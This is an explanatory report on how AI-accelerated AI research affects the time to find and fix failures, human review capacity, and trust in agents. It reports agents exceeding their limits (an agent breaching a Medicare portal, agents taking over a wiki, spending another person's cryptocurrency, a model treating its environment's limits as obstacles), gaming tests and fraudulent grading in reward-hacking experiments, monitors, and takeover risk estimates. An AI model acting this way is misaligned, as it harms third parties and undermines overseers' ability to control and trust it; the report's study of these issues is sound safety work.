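| Explosion | AI raises research productivity by 20%, then 10 times, then 100 times and more, and soon overcomes each bottleneck | Algorithmic progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in staff or compute |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the loop going | Automation rises while algorithmic progress does not speed up |
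| Amdahl's law | AI takes over coding and experiments but not, for example, inventing new research programmes | Companies replace junior engineers with AI but keep hiring scientists |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | Researchers keep taking on tasks that did not exist before |

Results from Anthropic in 2026 count against the simplest version of the fizzle, because automation and the pace of progress have risen together. They don't rule out a later fizzle, and they also fit the Amdahl's law scenario, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls at whatever AI can't do.

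Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. For example, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard at the time of the workshop. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that the tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

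Both sides can get around this by naming their bottleneck before the evidence arrives. Someone who thinks compute is the limit should expect extra AI labour to achieve little if the supply of chips stays the same. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper test: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

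For someone who thinks the limit is judgement, the best evidence in the workshop report may be how a company divides its compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. Chips are scarce, so a company that gives most of them to AI's ideas probably believes those ideas are good, though it could be wrong. The split is also harder to fake than a survey answer.

Toner and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one level of research work to the next, starting with engineering, then running experiments, proposing ideas, and finally setting strategy. When they wrote in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress at those levels until shortly before AI can do all the research.

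## How would faster progress shorten the time to find and fix failures?

When an AI system fails without doing much harm, people have until more capable models arrive to find the cause and fix it. If capabilities improve twice as fast, that time halves. AI can speed up repairs too, so fixing failures in time becomes harder only if repairs speed up less than capabilities do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took months to notice some of the things their agents had done and to tell the people affected. Better AI could have removed part of that delay, but some of it occurred because nobody had emailed the people affected.

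### From failure to repair

After a failure, someone has to notice it, work out why it happened, change the model or its safeguards, and test the change. The company also has to tell the people affected, and governments may have to change their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the company's response to serious safety incidents into similar stages, from detection to external reporting.

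AI probably helps most with noticing failures. At OpenAI, a model reviews what internal agents have done, rates the severity of any problem within 30 minutes and alerts people, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*. The model flagged every case that employees had reported, and others they would probably have missed. People still had to review about 1,000 conversations that it rated as moderately severe, many of which were deliberate tests.

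AI can also search old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during testing. One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed about 4,000 working years.

Understanding a failure depends on what records the company has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers should save for investigators, and discusses how an agent's tools and written reasoning can help explain what it did. AI can read such records quickly, but only if someone saved them. In Anthropic's search, good records helped show that all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and that a configuration mistake had left the models online.

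Agents can correct a faulty setting or a bug within hours, but changing how a model behaves may require more training, and the fix then takes at least as long as the training run. Similarly, a company can run a thousand tests at once, but if a failure appears only after an agent has worked alone for three days, each test for it must run for at least three days.

OpenAI trained a model to keep working for long periods, and the model sometimes treated the limits of its environment as one more obstacle. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Pausing access prevents further harm during the repair, so a company that notices a failure quickly and is willing to lose some work doesn't have to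 fix it quickly.

AI helps least with the last steps. It can draft a warning in seconds, but a company has to decide to send it and somebody has to read it. Clymer and colleagues think governments might also need new legal powers to intervene rapidly, and using AI to draft a law doesn't make a parliament pass it faster.

### When does the margin shrink?

Suppose a repair takes 12 months, and AI can do six months of that work four times faster. That work then takes one and a half months, and the whole repair takes seven and a half. But if capabilities also advance twice as fast, then by the time the repair is ready, AI will have advanced by what used to take 15 months, compared with 12 months if AI hadn't sped up either one.

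Because of this, a repair that would have been ready in time can come too late. For example, a fault might become dangerous after models make another 14 months of progress at the old pace. At that pace, the repair is ready two months before the fault becomes dangerous. At double the pace, the fault becomes dangerous in seven months, two weeks before the repair is ready.

Amdahl's law gives the general condition. Let *a* be the acceleration factor, p the share of the repair that AI can speed up, and s how many times faster AI makes that share. The margin shrinks when

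a > 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The right-hand side is the speed-up of the whole repair, which is 1.6 in the example. The outcome therefore depends on whether capabilities are advancing more than 1.6 times as fast as before. METR estimated about 2 for Anthropic but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

| Acceleration factor | Old-pace progress during the 7.5-month repair | Margin compared with before |
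|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9.75 months | Larger |
| 1.6 | 12 months | The same |
| 2 | 15 months | Smaller |
| 3 | 22.5 months | Much smaller |

So at the low end of METR's range, people would have more time than before. The table also assumes a constant pace. If progress sped up steadily from 2 to 3 times the old rate during the repair, nearly 19 months' worth of progress at the old rate would occur in that time.

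Making AI even faster at its half of the work wouldn't help much. If it did those six months of work instantly, the other six would remain, and at twice the old rate, 12 months' worth of progress would happen in that time. That would only restore the original margin. Giving AI a larger share of the work would help more. At four times human speed, AI would have to take over eight of the 12 months of work to keep up with a doubling of the rate of progress, and almost 11 to keep up with a tripling. This calculation doesn't show whether AI could do that much safety work well.

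The 12 months are hypothetical, but one real fix may take about as long. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks AI companies' security is too weak to prevent the theft of their models and methods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he estimates fixing this would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. If progress were twice as fast as before, those six to 12 months would bring as much progress as one to two years did at the old rate.

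Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Weak security would make other failures harder to fix, because if a company slowed down to repair a dangerous model, someone who had stolen it could carry on.

### How long the steps took in 2026

The best-documented case is an OpenAI agent's breach of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on these records, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) supplies the last two dates in September.

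| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| An agent researching medical spending breached the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI had recorded the incident internally | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | September 10 | 83 |
| The agency's staff saw the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency confirmed the weakness | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learned of it | About September 19 | 92 |
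| OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing | September 22 | 95 |
| The prime minister told the public | September 24 | 97 |

The agent obtained some non-public data, but no personal information, according to the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach. He said it happened on July 18, a month later than the date in the documents. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing, 12 days after OpenAI's email. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so new rules will come more than six months after the breach.

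If a monitor had caught the agent immediately and everything else had taken just as long, the public would have heard after 43 days instead of 97. That is a little more than twice as fast, enough to keep up if capability progress doubled in speed but not if it tripled. The next largest delay was the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, which OpenAI could have shortened without better AI.

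AI speeds up the discovery of failures only where someone has set it to monitor for them. OpenAI already had a monitor that could rate a problem within half an hour. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and it extended monitoring to all of those runs only after such incidents.

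Anthropic was about as slow in another case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who described the delay as two months, called it unacceptable.

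By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. For example, a model spent cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet on June 26, and OpenAI discovered this in September. The most recent case, on October 6, became public within ten days. A model that grades other models had tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. This doesn't show that OpenAI had become faster, because any October incident that took two months to find would not yet have been on the list.

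OpenAI knew about another incident for weeks before the public did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The events closely resembled those that led other OpenAI agents to attack the company Hugging Face in July. While OpenAI kept quiet, other developers couldn't check whether their own agents were doing something similar.

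The rules didn't clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone. It had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. On September 16, less than two weeks after the story broke, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six incident reports. A company under public pressure can quickly change the rules it writes for itself, but nobody can force it to keep them.

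Outsiders may still be seeing only a minority of the cases. California sued OpenAI in November. According to Way Into AI, the state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly disclosed 27 of those cases. No court has tested the claim yet.

### What insiders know first

The agent that breached the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an internal research model was among the Anthropic models that gained unauthorized access to outside systems before release. People outside the companies couldn't test these models, and in some cases didn't know they existed.

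This gap widens as progress speeds up, even if companies release their models as promptly as before. If staff use a model for three months before its release and progress is twice as fast, outsiders are behind by what used to be six months of progress. Outsiders also need time to study a model after its release, and by then the company may be using its successor.

Internal use has advantages too. OpenAI found the problems with its persistent model while only a limited group had access to it, which is much better than finding them after millions of customers have started using it. But the people who learn from such failures work for the company that decides how much to reveal.

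METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how little information outsiders have about such incidents. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will appear more often on such a list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR also found that many public descriptions contained too little information to interpret the incidents easily.

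Clymer and colleagues propose that governments continuously evaluate internal models and that companies quickly report potentially catastrophic risks to their governments. They argue that a government's ability to limit the harm depends on how long it has between learning of a dangerous capability and that capability reaching people who would misuse it. Continuous evaluation would give governments more time without slowing the research. It would have done little about the Medicare breach, which came from an agent's actions during a run, not from an unmeasured capability.

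### Does harm have to wait for adoption?

Some sceptics think the speed of AI research matters much less than this arithmetic suggests. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology has its effects when people use it, not when its capabilities improve. Adoption can take decades because organizations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. If they are right, people have to finish a repair before hospitals, banks and armies depend on the next model, which could be years after that model is built.

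The companies' own sales provide some support for this view. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slow adoption is one possible answer.

AI companies adopt new models very quickly, and OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers. AI agents could also affect people who never chose to use them. An agent entered an Australian government portal although nobody in the government had adopted it, and the Philadelphia police hadn't asked Claude for help with their murder cases.

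The harm in those cases was small, which gives the sceptics some support. Australia's deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". The incidents show that agents can cause trouble before anyone outside adopts them, but not that they can cause a catastrophe at that stage. For many kinds of serious harm, an AI system would need control over something important, and people can be slow to hand that over. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki sees risks spreading into the physical world as AI takes a larger role in commanding robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. How far those risks spread depends partly on how widely AI is adopted.

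Slow adoption therefore gives people more time to deal with a model that gives bad medical advice than with one that plants errors in its successor's training data. The second failure can happen without any customers if a company uses its own agents for research, as the leading companies already do.

### How worried are informed people?

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and used to be head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk of AI systems disempowering humanity in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

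Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that building it next year would end in a takeover well over 30% of the time. That fits his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He worries partly about time, because he doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

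Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35% to 40%, according to StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He gave this estimate in August, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Because his estimate covers 14 years rather than the one year covered by Christiano's 10%, it may imply less danger in the near future.

Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, is more sceptical, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the discussion introduced by *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. These are probabilities of very fast progress, not of disaster, so they can't be compared with Christiano's. But 20% is high for a sceptic, and Erdil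 agreed with Kokotajlo that society needs a plan for either case.

Ajeya Cotra observed in an October 2025 interview with Wiblin that how dangerous people think AI is depends heavily on how fast they think it will change the world. She said experts' views of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000. A person's estimates of dates and risks are therefore less independent than they look, because one mistaken belief about speed could make both wrong.

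Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the disagreement. Eighty losses of control among billions of runs would be fewer than one in ten million, which is a better record than most human institutions could have. But a search finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to recognize, and the number of runs is growing quickly.

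## How does automation reduce what people can check?

Agents produce more work than people can read, and people who stop doing the work gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. AI reviewers can do some of the checking, and they already catch some faults that people miss. It is much less clear how many faults the AI reviewers miss, and a fault that nobody catches during AI research can end up in the next model.

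*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because faster research needs more checking, while fewer people are close enough to the work to do it. It can also narrow the gap if agents take over routine work and researchers spend the time they save on checking. But researchers might instead spend that time making models more capable, which would create still more to check.

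### More code for the same reviewers

In most software teams, a programmer proposes a change to shared code by submitting a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

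The best account of how this affects reviewers is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month.

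| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share where a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so about nine times as many changes went unreviewed by any person as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and to have already been giving all of it.

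Human reviewers still checked AI's work. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers who had accepted a lot of broken code would have had to remove some of it. But engineers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it, and agents make repairs easier. By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The study doesn't establish whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The researchers did find that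 in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reverts would reveal even less about AI research. Somebody complains within the hour when a bug breaks a customer's web page, but a bug that makes a safety test slightly too easy gives the model a good score, and people seldom investigate good scores.

Other companies have instead kept more of their human review and let the queue of code waiting for it grow, giving up much of the speed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote about 30% more code, but the number of finished tasks rose by 12% at most, and possibly not at all. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

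*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared pull requests to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and mid-2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Together, the 183% and 36% figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code, though this estimate is crude because the figures cover slightly different sets of changes. Among changes from accounts that submit in bulk, usually with automated tools, the share that received any human review fell below 30%.

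Some of the decline in review comments may be harmless. Many comments used to be about spacing and variable names, which an AI tool can deal with first. But comment counts don't show whether a reviewer had nothing to add or didn't look.

Google's figures suggest that its staff are still fairly involved. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), up from 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Yet only 11.9% of Google's pull requests involved little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research "but humans remain involved". Even so, 11.9% is almost one pull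 request in eight, and someone can interact with an agent at length without reading its code.

### Losing the knowledge needed to judge the work

Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume of work only if they understood what they were reading. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes systems harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge do less of the work and get out of practice, but still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

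Bodkin and colleagues cite two recent experiments that support this. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin randomly chose which developers could use AI while learning a new programming library. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, both of which a reviewer has to do. They were not significantly faster on average. A 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who wrote essays with AI remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

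Both experiments tested people on something they had only just done or learned, so they don't show that an engineer with twenty years' experience forgets how training code works after a year of delegating it. The danger is clearer for future reviewers, because people have usually learned to judge this kind of work by doing junior-level work, and agents now do much of that.

Experienced staff report losing touch with their own projects. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, and another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that people were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said that staff had little choice but to ask one model to read another's output.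 A generation or so of models earlier, he said, people were still reading the code. These few people chose to speak up, and nobody knows how typical they are.

People also learn about each other's work by asking for help. An Anthropic employee described how colleagues used to ask each other for help with a script, and how each request created "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster, and using it doesn't leave anyone owing a favour, so people ask each other less. A researcher who doesn't ask colleagues for help may not hear that another team changed how it filters data.

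Chan and colleagues reasonably suggest that automation could improve oversight, because people who work at a higher level can build more complicated things that still behave roughly as they intended. They compare this to programming, where few people read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. But programmers can trust compilers because they translate exact instructions according to fixed rules and rarely have bugs. A person's request to an agent leaves most of the details open, and the agent fills them in, perhaps differently each time. People can safely stop checking this lower-level work only once it is as reliable as a compiler's, or once something else checks it.

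Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring how well teams understand their own research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, call in the team responsible at short notice and ask them to explain it without help from AI. The auditors would ask how the code behaves and why the team made its main decisions, but not why the trained model acts as it does, since nobody fully knows that. If the team failed, it would have to stop work on that research until it understood it, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on the research in the meantime.

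A company wouldn't need many of these audits to discover a widespread problem. If people fail to understand a share f of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if f is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. No company has tried the method yet, so it isn't clear how often good researchers would fail, or whether auditors could tell real understanding from a quick review the night before.

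### When AI checks AI

At Anthropic, Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. In a test on the bugs behind the company's past incidents, Claude would have caught a third of them. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so adding Claude to human review is a real improvement. But the test doesn't show what would happen if Claude replaced human review, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught in time and Claude might have missed.

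The main worry about replacing human reviewers with AI is that the author and the reviewer may miss the same mistakes. Suppose some code contains 100 bugs and each reviewer misses 40. If two reviewers miss bugs independently, about 16 bugs get past both. Now suppose that no model in the family ever notices 20 of the bugs, and that each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the other 80, which again makes 40. Two reviewers then miss about 25 bugs between them, and no matter how many more the company adds from that family, they will still miss the same 20.

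Models seem to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had made the models. Those models are now old, and answering test questions isn't the same as reviewing code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that using a reviewer model from another company solves the problem.

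Catching a fault may not be enough either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. In most of the experiments, agents could also see what their teammates had submitted, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. These are some of the results:

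| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. This may be because a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Acceptance makes matters worse by also suggesting that cheating is allowed. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

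Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. In teams whose shared record was still empty, a third of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, where they were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

Larger groups behaved similarly. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. No labels showed what the system had accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

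Warnings reduced cheating more than rejections did. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A company could fairly easily hide rejected work from other agents and send them a warning instead.

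The 94% isn't a forecast for real research teams, because every task contained a test that honest code couldn't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. However, another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did. The contrast between 7% and 94% is still relevant to real teams, because companies mostly test models one at a time, and a model that looks honest alone may behave very differently after reading other models' work.

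### How flaws could reach the next model

In Vaid's experiments, cheating habits didn't spread far on their own. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a small difference. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

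Vaid used finished models, so none of these agents learned anything permanently. But if a company trains its next model on work that its agents submitted and its tests accepted, the new model learns from any cheating the tests missed. Several studies that Vaid cites found that models that learn to cheat on some tasks in training go on to misbehave on unrelated ones.

A grading mistake is probably the easiest of these flaws to pass on, since a grader applies it to every answer of the same kind. Faulty code can do similar damage. If an agent writes a data filter that wrongly discards examples of models admitting mistakes, the next model and every later one will be trained on fewer of them until someone reads the filter. Bodkin and colleagues point out that people may not be able to detect such a flaw at all once it has reached a trained model.

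Training data can carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. When the researchers instead trained the first model to misbehave, a fresh copy trained on its numbers picked up some of the misbehaviour, even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. AI models asked to look for the hidden trait in the data couldn't reliably find it.

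This works because the two models began as the same set of numbers. Training the second to imitate the first on any task moves its numbers slightly in the direction the first one's had already moved, so it picks up the fondness for owls too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically for very small training steps. For the same reason, the trait generally didn't pass between models with different starting points, which is the main limit on the effect. A model trained from scratch should therefore be fairly safe from its predecessor's hidden traits, while an update built on the same base model may not be. The experiments were artificial, since real training data comes from many sources and a favourite animal is a very simple trait. But they do show that having someone read AI-written data isn't enough to make it safe.

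Whether inherited flaws die out or build up depends on how many survive each round. Let F be the number of flaws in one generation of models, n the number of new ones that each generation adds, and h the average number of flaws that each existing flaw leaves in the next generation after all the checks. Then

next F = h × F + n

Suppose each generation of models adds ten new flaws, and each existing flaw causes an average of h flaws in the next generation. The total per generation settles at 12.5 if h is 0.2 and at 50 if h is 0.8. If h is above 1, the total grows without limit, which could happen if one flaw in a grader caused the next model to learn several bad habits. Training from scratch and better checking both lower h. Its real value is unknown, and probably differs a great deal between a typing error in code and a mistake in how a company scores honesty.

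### Could AI reviewers do better than tired people?

Human review is less thorough than it sounds. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the push for AI. An AI reviewer can read the four-hundredth change of the day as closely as the first. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave far more extensive records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would find unacceptable. Future agents may also make fewer mistakes than people, so reviewers would have fewer to catch.

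For ordinary bugs, this argument is strong and may already be right. Vaid's reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, and a tired engineer would probably catch fewer. But those cheats were all of one known kind and visible in the code. There is much less evidence about faults that take judgement to see, such as an experiment that measures the wrong thing, or about an agent that is trying to hide something from the reviewer.

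A company could settle much of this with an experiment on its own staff. It would plant known flaws in ordinary code, datasets and experiment reports, and randomly assign each piece to people, an AI reviewer or both. The most useful result would be the number of flaws that people catch and the AI misses. If there were almost none, human review of that kind of work would add little except delay. If there were many, dropping human review would let through flaws that the company's revert rate might never show. The reviewers would need to work at their normal pace and not know which pieces had planted flaws, since people read more carefully during a test.

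Chan and colleagues propose something close to this for sabotage, which they call oversight red-teaming. A company would direct an AI system to subvert its research and check whether its everyday oversight detects the sabotage. Both tests are limited to flaws that people have thought of planting. To learn about other flaws, the same group suggests recording who or what had reviewed defects that surfaced later, and how long they took to appear. They rate this as the most laborious of their oversight measures for a company to adopt. It would also miss any flaw that hasn't surfaced yet.

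## How would people come to trust AI systems with research?

People would come to trust AI systems with research mostly by using them. An agent does a small job well, so its user corrects it less often, lets it act without asking, and starts running several agents at once. Each step seems sensible, and nobody has to decide whether to trust AI with research as a whole. But people also delegate more for reasons that have little to do with how the agent would behave if a mistake could do serious damage.

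### Trust and trustworthiness

In this debate, trust usually means what people are willing to delegate to a system, while trustworthiness is how the system behaves when it matters. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and other machines. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it even when it is failing, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did when they let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers trusted them too little and lost the benefits. Calibration also means trusting a machine more for some jobs than for others.

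Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People can rely on something they don't trust. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them. Heavy use of agents at AI companies is therefore weak evidence that the staff trust them.

### How delegation grows

The best evidence on how delegation grows comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the year to May 2026, Anthropic's staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often.

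This is what we would expect if Claude was improving. But people also make fewer corrections when they stop looking closely, and in the May figures a session counted as a success only if it needed no correction. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from inattention, although that alone probably couldn't double a success rate.

Users also grant wider permissions as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

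Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder was more sceptical about the same figures, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The increase is decent evidence that experienced users are still watching. It is weaker evidence that they would catch something dangerous, because people often interrupt for other reasons. About 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. They may also have worked differently from the start, because the study compared people who had signed up within the previous five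 months, and anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day.

The next step is to supervise several agents at once. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more at the same time, counting the subagents that their agents start.

Review can then become a formality. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to agree.

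Developers checked what agents did even less closely than what agents wrote. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as going online or opening files that contain passwords, without looking closely. Developers who read code carefully were only slightly less likely to do this than the others (61% compared with 67%). This matters because an agent can delete a database or leak a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

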